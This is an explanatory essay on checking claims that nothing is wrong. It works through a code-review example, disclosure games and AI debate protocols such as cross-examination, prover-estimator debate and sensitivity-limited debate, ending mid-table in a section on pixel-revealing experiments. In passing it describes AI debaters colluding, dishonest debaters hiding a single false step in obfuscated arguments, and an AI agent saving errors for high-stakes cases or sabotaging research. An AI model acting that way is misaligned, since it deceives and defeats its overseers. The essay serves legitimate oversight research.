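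| Lowest error of any rule | 25% | 9% |

When most routes are sound, a check is well worth making as long as the developer doesn't choose the route. Letting the developer choose is barely better than approving everyone. When c is 0.5, the coin toss ties with always refusing, but they make different mistakes. Always refusing turns away every honest developer, while the coin toss approves all of them, along with half of those who have one bad route. Approval under the coin toss means little, because exactly half of the approved applications have a bad route.

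Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that a listener who checks one of two facts can keep the error to 1/3 or less, whatever the claim and the probabilities. The error for an absence claim can reach that limit. If the two routes are never both bad and the other three cases are equally likely, the L-principle implies an error of at least 1/3.

The same argument applies to the reviewer with 200 routes, 20 readings and a 30% chance that exactly one route is bad. If the reviewer would approve a sound application after reading some set of 20, a developer whose bad route is among the other 180 can make the same statements and also be approved. If the bad route is equally likely to be anywhere, any rule that approves every sound application is wrong at least 0.3 × 180/200 = 27% of the time. Refusing some sound applications only raises the error, since always refusing is wrong 70% of the time, so nothing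 the developer says can bring it below 27%. Reading 20 routes at random achieves that minimum. Approving everyone is wrong 30% of the time, and so is approving everyone who can show 20 sound routes of their own choosing.

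## An opponent who can show the counterexample

The security engineer now takes part too, and earns a bonus if the reviewer rejects the developer's claim. The reviewer asks the engineer to name one bad route, reads that route, and rejects the claim if the route is bad. If the route is sound, or the engineer names none, the reviewer approves the application. The developer doesn't have to show anything, and the reviewer reads at most one route. The reviewer is never wrong as long as the engineer names a bad route whenever there is one.

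The 27% minimum error no longer applies. A developer with a bad route can still say anything an honest developer would, but the engineer can show a bad route only if the application has one.

The reviewer now relies on the engineer's silence, much as the court relied on Simons's failure to produce a licence. The inference again needs four premises:

1. The engineer knows of a bad route if there is one.
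2. The engineer can show it to the reviewer.
3. The engineer wants the reviewer to reject the claim.
4. The engineer has not agreed with the developer to keep quiet.

Let q be the probability that the engineer would have shown a bad route if one existed, which depends on all four premises. With a prior probability p of a bad route, Bayes' rule gives

P(bad route exists, after the engineer shows none) = p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

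This is the formula for clean random readings with q in place of k/n, so the engineer's silence is worth as much as reading a fraction q of the routes at random. With the earlier prior of 30%:

| Chance that the engineer would have shown a bad route | Probability of a bad route after silence | Clean random readings with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 17.6% | 100 |
| 90% | 4.1% | 180 |
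| 99% | 0.4% | 198 |

Small doubts about the premises add up. If each premise holds with 95% probability, given that those before it hold, q is only 81%, and there is still a 7% chance of a bad route after the silence.

### Why opposed interests help

The idea that rivals will bring out the truth is an old one, and Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when it holds. They found that a well-informed, strategically sophisticated decision maker, such as a buyer who assumes the worst about silent sellers, may not need competition. Competition is not generally enough for a decision maker who is neither. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker can get by with less knowledge and sophistication.

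According to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), which restates the key condition, all the information is revealed if in every state of the world some party wants that state to be known. The 200 routes seem to satisfy this condition, since the engineer wants the reviewer to know about a bad route and the developer wants the reviewer to know if there is none. But the result concerns parties who can verify what they say, and the developer can't verify in 20 readings that all 200 routes are sound.

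In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study speakers who can prove only some of their claims and who talk in turn to a decision maker. The decision maker may know very little about their preferences or strategies. If the decision maker knows only that the speakers want different things, "surprisingly little provability" is enough for full and correct conclusions. Whenever the decision maker is about to draw a mistaken conclusion, some speaker gains by correcting it. In an earlier paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), they give trials, political debates and lobbying as examples.

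For the routes, someone only has to be able to prove that a particular route is bad. With that ability, the reviewer can get more than a yes or no from the developer. Suppose the reviewer asks for a list of all the bad routes, and the engineer wins by showing a bad route that is not on it. If the developer loses more from a rejected list than from a longer one, the developer will list every bad route and have no reason to add sound ones. The reviewer then learns the state of all 200 routes from at most one reading.

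### What can go wrong with the opponent

An engineer who can open only 150 of the 200 routes can't expose a flaw in the other 50, so q is at most 75% if the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere. Gentzkow and Kamenica show how badly competition can work when the rivals can't show evidence about each other. Two companies each make a drug that works well for any given consumer with probability 20%. Half the consumers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance that it works well is above 50%. Each company can publish test results that tell every consumer whether its own drug works for them, or it can publish nothing. Their shares of consumers are then as follows, with company 1 first:

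| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company gets more customers by publishing nothing, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. Two companies that colluded to maximise their joint sales would both publish. But if each company could publish results about the other's drug, it would want to, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. A rival software vendor who can show the reviewer only its own routes therefore can't replace an engineer with access to the developer's routes.

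The reviewer must also be able to trust what the opponent shows. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on two opposed parties when both are well informed and would lose more by misreporting than they could gain. Here the reviewer reads the route the engineer names, so the engineer gains nothing by naming a sound one. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out evidence with useless messages. That assumption is unrealistic for a reviewer with 20 readings, but limiting the engineer to one named route is a simple protection against such messages.

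An engineer who could show a bad route may still keep quiet. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention equilibria in which each party says nothing because speaking would prompt others to reveal something worse. An engineer who wrote route 143 and knows that it is bad might not report route 57, for fear that someone would respond by reporting route 143.

Showing evidence can also be expensive. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that adding a sender can then leave the receiver worse off, because each sender discloses less when the others disclose more. In a simpler model than theirs, two engineers each receive $1,000 if the reviewer rejects the claim, no matter who exposed the flaw, and writing up a flaw costs $500 worth of time. One engineer alone would always write it up. With two, there is an equilibrium in which each writes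 it up half the time, since writing and keeping quiet are then both worth $500 on average. A quarter of the time, neither reports the flaw. Paying every engineer who names a bad route, and nobody else, would solve this.

Finally, the developer might buy the engineer's silence. If approval is worth $50,000 to the developer and the engineer's bonus is $1,000, any payment in between leaves both better off. No such payment exists if the bonus is at least as large as the value of approval. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) similarly argues that AI debaters have a reason to collude once the game stops being zero-sum, that is, once one side's gain is no longer the other's loss. This could happen if the designers reward both debaters whenever both answers look good.

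The remaining premise, that the opponent knows of the flaw, is probably the hardest to ensure, and the most encouraging theory assumes it.

### How little a judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how much of a debate a judge must read. Two debaters with unlimited computing power argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question by writing messages in turn. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the messages, and can use the bits already read to choose the next one. The *debate query complexity* of the question is the smallest number of bits the judge must read for the honest debater to be able to secure the right verdict, whatever the other debater does. This measure counts only what the judge reads, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

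Suppose the claim is that 1,024 items are all clean, and each item is one bit. The opponent writes the number of an item, which takes 10 bits because 2^10 = 1,024. The judge reads those 10 bits and then the item itself, and accepts the claim if the item is clean. If there is a bad item, an honest opponent names it. If there is none, every number the opponent could write points to a clean item. The judge reads 11 bits in total, compared with 1,024 for a certificate.

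No debate can settle the claim if the judge reads fewer than 11 bits. A judge who reads 10 bits has one place to look first, two possible places to look second, four third, and so on, for a total of at most 1,023 places across all possible debates. At least one of the 1,024 items would then never affect the verdict, even when it is the only bad one. Choosing bits at random and accepting a wrong verdict up to a third of the time doesn't help much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge would still need to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 7 here.

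The claim that some item is bad also costs 11 bits, since the same debate settles both. The large difference between proving presence and proving absence, 1 bit against 1,024, has gone. (For real routes the count in bits is less informative than the count of readings, because reading a route takes far longer than reading its number. The judge reads one route.)

Claims that mix "some" and "every" take more turns to debate. Earlier, the developer needed 20 readings to prove that each of 20 folders contains a documented route. In a debate, the engineer names a folder and claims it has none, the developer names a documented route in that folder, and the reviewer reads only that route. Brown-Cohen and colleagues generalize this method. At each "and" in the question, the debater who says the answer is no picks the part that fails, and at each "or", the debater who says yes picks the part that holds.

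### Cross-examination

Some claims, such as the developer's claim that most of the 200 routes are safe, can't be refuted by a single counterexample, and a certificate for this one requires the reviewer to read 101 routes. The developer can write a running tally of the number of safe routes among the first one, the first two, and so on up to 200. If the final figure is false, at least one step in the tally must be wrong. The engineer points to that step, say entry 57, and the reviewer reads entries 56 and 57 and route 57. If the tally went up by one and route 57 is bad, the developer has lost. The engineer can also point to the last entry if it isn't above 100.

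This technique is called *cross-examination*, and it works for any computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the computation as a circuit made of elementary steps called gates. Each gate combines two earlier bits using an operation such as "and" or "or".

1. One debater writes down the value of every gate.
2. The other either accepts the result or points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
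3. The judge reads the number of that gate, then its value and its two inputs, and checks the step.

If the final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct steps from the true input lead to the correct answer. If every gate is right, the second debater has no error to point to. The number of the gate takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and the check takes three more:

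debate query complexity ≤ log₂(circuit size) + 3

The claim that 1,024 items are all clean requires 1,023 "and" gates, so this general method uses about 13 bits, two more than the direct one. For a circuit with a billion gates, it uses about 33 bits.

Debate also lets a judge who reads very little settle absence claims whose domain is too large to list. An example is the earlier claim that no assignment of values to 200 variables makes a formula true. Suppose the formula consists of 1,000 clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions on single variables to hold. The opponent writes down an assignment that supposedly works, the prover names a clause that it violates, and the judge reads that clause and the values of its three variables. That takes about 40 bits: 10 for the clause's number, 27 for the clause and 3 for the values. The judge never has to consider the other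 2^200 − 1 assignments, but the opponent may have to search through a great many to find one that works.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem says exactly which questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

DQC stands for debate query complexity. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP. The suffix "poly" means the computer also gets a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on n.

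One half of the proof builds on Irving and colleagues' result that debate can settle any question in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge. That judge might have to read the whole transcript, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have one debater write out every step that judge would take and the other point to a wrong step. The real judge then checks only one step. In the other half, a judge who reads a·log₂ n bits, for some constant a, has fewer than n^a places it could ever look. The debaters can therefore leave out the rounds the judge would never read, and a table of where the judge looks next is short enough to serve as the advice.

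The hidden constant matters in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That figure fits a circuit of roughly a million gates, but for one with n³ gates their bound gives about 63, which is still very little to read. It is hard to find out whether the bound is far from the true minimum, because proving that some efficiently solvable problem needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, and the best such result so far is about 5n.

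They leave open whether debates between actual language models behave this way, and what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### Debates in which the honest side loses

Kovařík and Carey reached much more pessimistic conclusions about what looks like the same problem. In their *feature debate*, a world is an infinite list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The debaters each propose a value for the same function of those features, and then they take turns revealing N features each. They reveal only true values, on the assumption that the judge could check a disputed feature and penalise a lie. The judge knows how probable each world is and estimates the function's value by averaging it across the worlds that fit the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

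Kovařík and Carey prove two propositions about how long such a debate has to be. Suppose each debater can reveal N features. If the answer depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1, the error in the worst world can reach 1, the maximum, and for some questions the average error is 1/2.

One source of trouble, called an *unfair question*, asks whether K features all equal 1. Suppose that K = 6, that every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that each debater can reveal four. All six features are in fact 1. The honest debater reveals four of them, and the opponent reveals four irrelevant features. Two relevant features remain hidden, so the judge assigns a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to all six being 1. An opponent who answered 0 is closer to this than an honest debater who answered 1, and wins.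 Either debater's best answer is 1/4, which is 3/4 away from the true answer of 1.

(The maximum error comes from a version in which a feature can take any value from 0 to 1 and the question is whether all of them are exactly 1. The judge then gives no chance to an unseen feature being exactly 1, and stays at 0 until the last one is out.)

Kovařík and Carey suggest that one warning sign of a bad debate is that the debaters' scores depend heavily on who speaks last. The unfair question would not trigger this warning, because the judge ends at 1/4 in either order.

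### What the judge should make of the silence

So Kovařík and Carey's judge fails on six features despite seeing eight revelations, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues' judge needs 11 bits for 1,024 items. According to a footnote in Kovařík and Carey's paper, their judge ignores the possibility that the debaters selected the evidence strategically. This judge therefore concludes nothing when the opponent doesn't reveal a 0. But a single 0 would have immediately lowered the judge's belief to 0, so an opponent who knew of one would have revealed it. If the opponent knows all six features and reveals no 0, the judge should conclude that they are all 1.

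Correcting only for the honest debater's selection would make matters worse. Of the 64 equally likely combinations of six features, 22 contain at least four 1s, and in any of those a debater could have shown four. If the debater picks them at random from the 1s available, the probability that all six are 1 is only 1/22, not 1/4. Almost everything depends on the opponent. If the opponent would reveal an existing 0 with probability q, the judge's belief should be 1 ÷ [1 + 21(1 − q)]:

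| Chance that the opponent would reveal a 0 | Belief that all six features are 1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 8.7% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% |

Even a judge who draws better inferences from silence can't settle every feature debate. Another of Kovařík and Carey's difficult questions is whether the number of features equal to 1 is odd. If each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the judge stays at 1/2 until the last relevant feature is revealed. No single feature would refute either side, so the opponent's silence is uninformative. Cross-examination solves this problem with a running tally, but a feature debate doesn't allow one because debaters can only reveal features. Kovařík and Carey consider it critical that debaters be able to make broader claims, which commit them to something the other side can attack.

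They also describe how a dishonest debater can stall by revealing an apparent problem, which forces the honest debater to use a turn revealing the fact that explains it away. For example, the engineer might show a route with no ownership check, and the developer would have to respond by showing the shared file that performs the check. Each false alarm takes two readings, so ten would use up a budget of 20. The reviewer can confirm that a named route lacks the check only by reading everything that a request to it passes through.

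A human or AI judge who is told only to "weigh the evidence both sides present" may well behave like the judge in a feature debate, and give weight to the developer's 20 clean routes but none to the engineer's silence, which is much stronger evidence. The instructions should say what the opponent had access to and what the opponent stood to gain. They should ask the opponent either to name one bad item or to state that a search of the whole domain found none, so that the judge can tell a failed search from one that never took place. They should also tell the judge to accept the absence claim if the opponent names nothing, provided that the opponent would very probably have found and shown any flaw that existed.

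The more common flaws are, the more reliably the opponent must expose them. Suppose the judge wants to be 95% sure that there is no flaw when the opponent shows none. If the prior chance of one bad route is 30%, an opponent who would expose it 88% of the time is good enough. In the example with six features, where a 0 is almost certain from the start, the opponent would have to expose one more than 99.7% of the time.

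## When the opponent cannot find the counterexample

So far the security engineer has either known of a bad route and named it, or known of none. An opponent may also know that a flaw exists without knowing where it is. With 200 routes, the engineer can find the flaw by reading all of them before the debate begins. But if the domain is too large to search, the engineer can truthfully say only that there is a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a flawless application.

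### A flaw that neither side can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of AI debate on physics problems, with people playing the debaters and the judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors apart from itself, picks some number X, and argues:

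1. There is no prime factor smaller than X.
2. There is no prime factor larger than X.

Both steps are absence claims, and at least one is false. The dishonest debater picks X so that neither step looks more suspicious than the other. An honest debater who could always tell which step to attack could also factor RSA-2048. Each answer would place a factor on one side of X, and about 2,000 answers, each halving the range, would identify it. So the honest debater can only reply that one of the steps must be wrong. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof that the quick test works.

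Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. The debater then defends each assertion with two more of the same kind, and exactly one of the resulting four is wrong. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and anyone who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one.

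"None of these 1,024 steps is false" is an absence claim, and an opponent's failure to refute it is almost no evidence for it, though the judge may not know this. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that errors in the proof of the quick test would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find an error would then be some evidence that the proof is correct.

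They saw no such visible difference in the physics problems. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, and the honest arguments were long and fragile too. One honest argument had around 30 steps with less than half of it worked out, and the widest gap between the debaters' probabilities for any of its end points was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater on such a point, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure.

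Cross-examination doesn't help here, because it requires the opponent to point to the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be either short or robust enough to hold unless it has many flaws.

### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, shift the job of locating the error from the opponent to the prover. In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent becomes an *estimator*, who only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

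1. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives each sub-claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability is supposedly wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That sub-claim becomes the new claim, and the debate continues until a human can judge what is left.

The prover earns points for correctly saying in which direction the estimator is wrong, and the estimator loses the same number. In the last round, the human's judgement determines whether the prover is correct. In earlier rounds, the test is whether the estimator's new probabilities agree with its previous ones, so an estimator who starts with a lie and later switches to the truth loses points at the switch. The stakes rise each round so that this loss outweighs whatever the lie gained.

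*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an earlier account of the protocol, gives the example of a programmer who submits all the logic for a task as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. The estimator can give it a low probability of working, and the prover can't point to any estimate that is clearly too low.

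The same goes for the argument with one false step among 1,024. The estimator gives each step a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. Any step the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by less than 0.1 percentage points and the prover gains almost nothing.

Unfortunately, the estimator can treat an honest prover in the same way. Suppose that all 1,024 steps are true, and the estimator says that exactly one is false and that it could equally well be any of them. The estimator is then completely wrong about the conclusion but still off by less than 0.1 points on each step. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover's argument to be *stable*. Suppose that somebody introduces errors into the answers to the sub-claims, in any pattern, so that each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

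P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

In the example, ε is 1/1,024 and the conclusion changes with certainty, so ρ has to be at least 1,024.

A prover who can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument will score at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average in a debate of d rounds by being honest, whatever the estimator does. If the prover often lies, some estimator can keep the average below that, whether or not the argument is stable. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, so each round must contain few sub-claims. A prover whose only argument is unstable can expect to lose even if the conclusion is true.

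These guarantees are about averages over many questions. A prover trained this way should end up answering nearly all questions correctly, but one who lies about a single application in 10,000 gives up hardly any reward. The estimator's strategy also has to be fitted to the particular prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. (Their 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the original preprint, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.)

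A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the prover and estimator are meant to be the same model or similar models, and that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. A developer who deliberately left route 143 open has this kind of advantage over the engineer.

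Barnes commented that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original write-up, and that the stability condition excludes any argument in which every step must be correct. The corrected definition allows such an argument, but only if ρ is at least the number of steps. It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the physics tests may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have found more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving considers the experiments since then too underpowered to detect the problem.

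### Checking a sub-claim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep the stability condition but do without the estimates. Everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims, a number of rounds d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true and which are false. If these answers don't support the claim under the agreed rule, the prover loses.
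2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the claim is to mistakes in the answers. If the result is above ρ, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation. The prover's answer to it is the claim for the next round.

After d rounds, a human judges the remaining sub-claim directly, and the prover wins if the answer given for it was right. The opponent never has to know which answers are wrong.

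The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*. Call a set of sub-claims a *sensitive block* if reversing the prover's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Now give each of the n sub-claims a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total that makes this possible:

minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ, where the weights in each sensitive block sum to at least 1

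The opponent picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's conclusion is false, the prover's wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would change the conclusion. Their combined weight is therefore at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

Li and colleagues' main example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 300 papers, and the prover says 200 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 50 of those 200 answers are wrong. Each of the 200 papers gets a weight of 1/50, so the sensitivity is 200/50 = 4, and checking one of the 200 at random catches a lie with probability 50/200 = 1/4. If the prover instead says 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong answer would overturn it.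 The sensitivity is then 50, and the prover would lose at once if the limit were 10.

An honest prover who can answer every sub-claim and stays within the limit always wins. A prover whose answer is wrong loses each run with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, this holds for every question and every prover strategy. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching the error is at least 1 in 64 per run, and at least 95% over 191 runs. If every claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking the whole argument would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgements.

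Li and colleagues also show that no other method can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements to be right with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false. The bound assumes that the questions at the ends of the argument are all different and that the checker can learn a human's answer only by asking for it.

### "None is bad" and "few are bad"

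If the claim is "none of n places is bad" and all of them are clean, each place is a sensitive block by itself. Each place then needs a weight of at least 1, so the sensitivity is n, as Li and colleagues note for any claim of this form. For the 200 routes, the sensitivity is 200, and an opponent who doesn't know where to look catches a single bad route with probability 1/200 per run. If the limit is 10, a developer who presents the claim in one step loses immediately, even if all the routes are sound.

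The developer could stay within the limit by splitting the claim gradually, first into halves of the application, then into quarters, and so on. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2. But it takes eight rounds to reach single routes, and 2^8 is 256, so the guaranteed chance of catching a bad route falls to 1 in 256.

The lower bound implies that being right 95% of the time takes at least 180 readings. This is consistent with the earlier result that the reviewer needs only one, because Li and colleagues count the opponent's readings together with the judge's. Somebody has to search, but if an engineer reads all 200 routes, the reviewer doesn't have to. Real engineers also do better than they would by picking routes blindly, because the code gives them clues about where to look.

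A weaker claim is much cheaper to check. Suppose the developer says that all 200 routes are sound but only has to defend the claim that fewer than a fraction e of them are bad. It now takes at least 200e bad routes to make the claim false. Giving each route a weight of 1/(200e) satisfies the definition, and the total is 1/e. The number of routes cancels out, so the sensitivity would be the same for two million. The figures below follow from Li and colleagues' definition:

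| Claim about 200 routes, all said to be sound | Sensitivity | Chance that one random check catches a false claim | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None is bad | 200 | at least 0.5% | 598 |
| Fewer than 1% are bad | 100 | at least 1% | 299 |
| Fewer than 5% are bad | 20 | at least 5% | 59 |
| Fewer than 10% are bad | 10 | at least 10% | 29 |
| Fewer than half are bad | 2 | at least 50% | 5 |

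(The runs are independent and can land on the same route twice, which is why the first row exceeds 200.)

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) finds the same trade-off with a single prover and no opponent. If a result stays the same when a fraction e of the answers behind it are wrong, around 1/e spot checks are enough.

Admitting to some bad routes makes a developer's claim more sensitive. If the limit is "fewer than 10 bad routes" and the developer lists five, then five more among the other 195 would break the claim, and the sensitivity rises from 20 to 195/5 = 39. If the developer lists nine, the sensitivity is 191, almost as high as for the strict claim. An overseer who wants developers to report flaws should therefore let them fix the flaws they report before the count begins.

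### When one missing check is enough for harm

"Fewer than 5% of routes are bad" can be true of an application with nine bad routes, any one of which might let a logged-in user read every customer's invoices. An attacker will look for those routes, so it helps little that most of the others are fine. The weaker claim is reasonable for flaws whose damage adds up slowly, such as broken links or misspelt labels, but not for missing ownership checks.

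Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, face the same choice with AI systems. They outline an argument that a company could use an AI agent for research without catastrophe, even though debate training only limits how often the agent makes errors. The agent works in an offline datacentre that the company regularly resets, and sabotage would require more bad actions than the error rate allows. They treat every remaining error as the worst possible one, since the agent might save its errors for the cases that matter. They say the argument fails where a few errors can cause great harm. The company also could no longer rely on the error rate staying low there, because retraining the agent would come too late. They suggest that humans may be most likely to notice the worst errors, but they are far from confident in this.

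Collecting more evidence doesn't necessarily make the strict claim more robust. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless reviewers, but it doesn't make a single bad route easier to find. Suppose five people review each of the 200 routes and the majority decides. Three wrong reviews out of 1,000 are enough to let a bad route through, so each review needs a weight of 1/3, and the sensitivity rises from 200 to 333.

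Changing the application works better. If it has a single central ownership check, the developer still has to defend the claim that no route bypasses that check. This claim is much more precise than "no route is bad", which depends on who is supposed to see which records. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and leave only the less precise ones to debate. If "no route bypasses the check" can be stated exactly enough for a program to verify, nobody has to search for an exception by hand.

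## Experiments in which debaters reveal pixels or quotations

Irving and colleagues included one experiment in their original proposal for AI debate. It used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with white strokes on a black background. Two AI debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and each named its digit at the start. They then took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen four or six. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. It picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

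| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate | Debate in which the liar needn't name a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The figures in the last column are lower because the liar could change its claim during the game, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

The debaters could reveal only white pixels, so the judge could learn that a stroke passes through a point, but never that a point is empty. Most of the successful lies were about 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. An 8 is roughly a 5 with extra strokes that close its loops, so nearly every white pixel in a 5 could also belong to an 8. The missing strokes distinguish the 5 from the 8. Irving and colleagues point out that an honest debater could have proved that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a black pixel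 where the 8 would be white, had the rules allowed it.

A better judge could have used what the liar left out as evidence. A liar who claims that a 5 is an 8 would benefit from revealing a pixel in the strokes that close the 8's loops, but never does. This judge was trained on random pixels, so it had not learned to take account of which pixels a debater avoided.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could talk freely and draw rectangles, but each could reveal only one pixel. If one debater says that a pixel is green and the other knows that it isn't, the other can win by revealing it, so not revealing it amounts to admitting that the pixel is green. They found it extremely hard to lie in this game, though they played it only informally.

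### Four cells out of 36

The pixel experiment compared debate with random evidence. A 2026 replication added a comparison with a single consultant who picks the evidence. It used digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, each in an ordinary and a "whitened" version. Whitening removes the simple statistical differences between classes, so only more complex patterns distinguish them. Each image was a grid of 36 cells, and the judge saw four.

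The agents could reveal any cells, including blank ones, but the judge saw hidden cells as zeros, and digit images normally store black as zero. A completely blank cell may therefore have looked the same as a hidden one, in which case the judge still couldn't tell where a stroke was missing.

Under consultancy, one agent named a class, such as "7" or "coat", and revealed four cells to support it. In debate, the prover named a class and revealed two cells, and the opponent revealed two more. In the first set of experiments, the judge had learned from random cells and was then "frozen", so it learned nothing more. The agents searched every possible sequence of moves for the best one, assuming the other side would do the same.

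The main measure was how often the prover named the correct class, since the prover's answer is what a user would get. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) likewise argues that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods.

| Images | Judge with four random cells | Judge's average over all choices of cells | Consultant's answer | Prover's answer in four-turn debate |
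|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Debate beat consultancy on all six sets of images, by 5 to 23 points. But averaging the judge's verdicts over all 58,905 ways to choose four of an image's 36 cells works about as well as debate, without anybody choosing evidence.

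The replication also varied the agents' skill by changing how many of their best options they picked from at random, such as a few or a few hundred. A consultant with no control over the cells does best to name the class that the judge favours on average, which is usually the right one. A fully skilled consultant looks for the combination of class and cells that makes the judge most confident. If the judge is confidently wrong about only one choice of cells in 1,000, the consultant still has about 59 misleading choices. As the consultant's control increased, the accuracy of its answers fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points in total.

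In debate, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the agents improved. The prover can't choose four misleading cells when an opponent picks two of them to make the prover's class look as unlikely as possible. The opponent mainly prevented the damage that a skilled consultant does. With each method at its best skill level, debate was only 0.4 to 2.9 points more accurate than consultancy.

### A judge who knows that somebody chose the evidence

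The frozen judge treats cells picked by an interested party as if they were drawn at random, which is the mistake behind the Monty Hall puzzle. The replication therefore also trained judges on selected evidence. At each step, the agents found their best moves against the current judge, and the judge then updated its prediction for the resulting cells towards the true class. A misleading set of cells soon stops fooling such a judge, because the judge is trained on the correct answer.

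There were three rules for scoring the opponent:

- The opponent names no class and only tries to lower the judge's confidence in the prover's class.
- The opponent names a class right after the prover does, and gains if the judge finds it more likely than the prover's.
- The opponent names a class only after all four cells are visible.

The results below are for judges who could see which class the prover had named.

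| Method | Digits | Clothing, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
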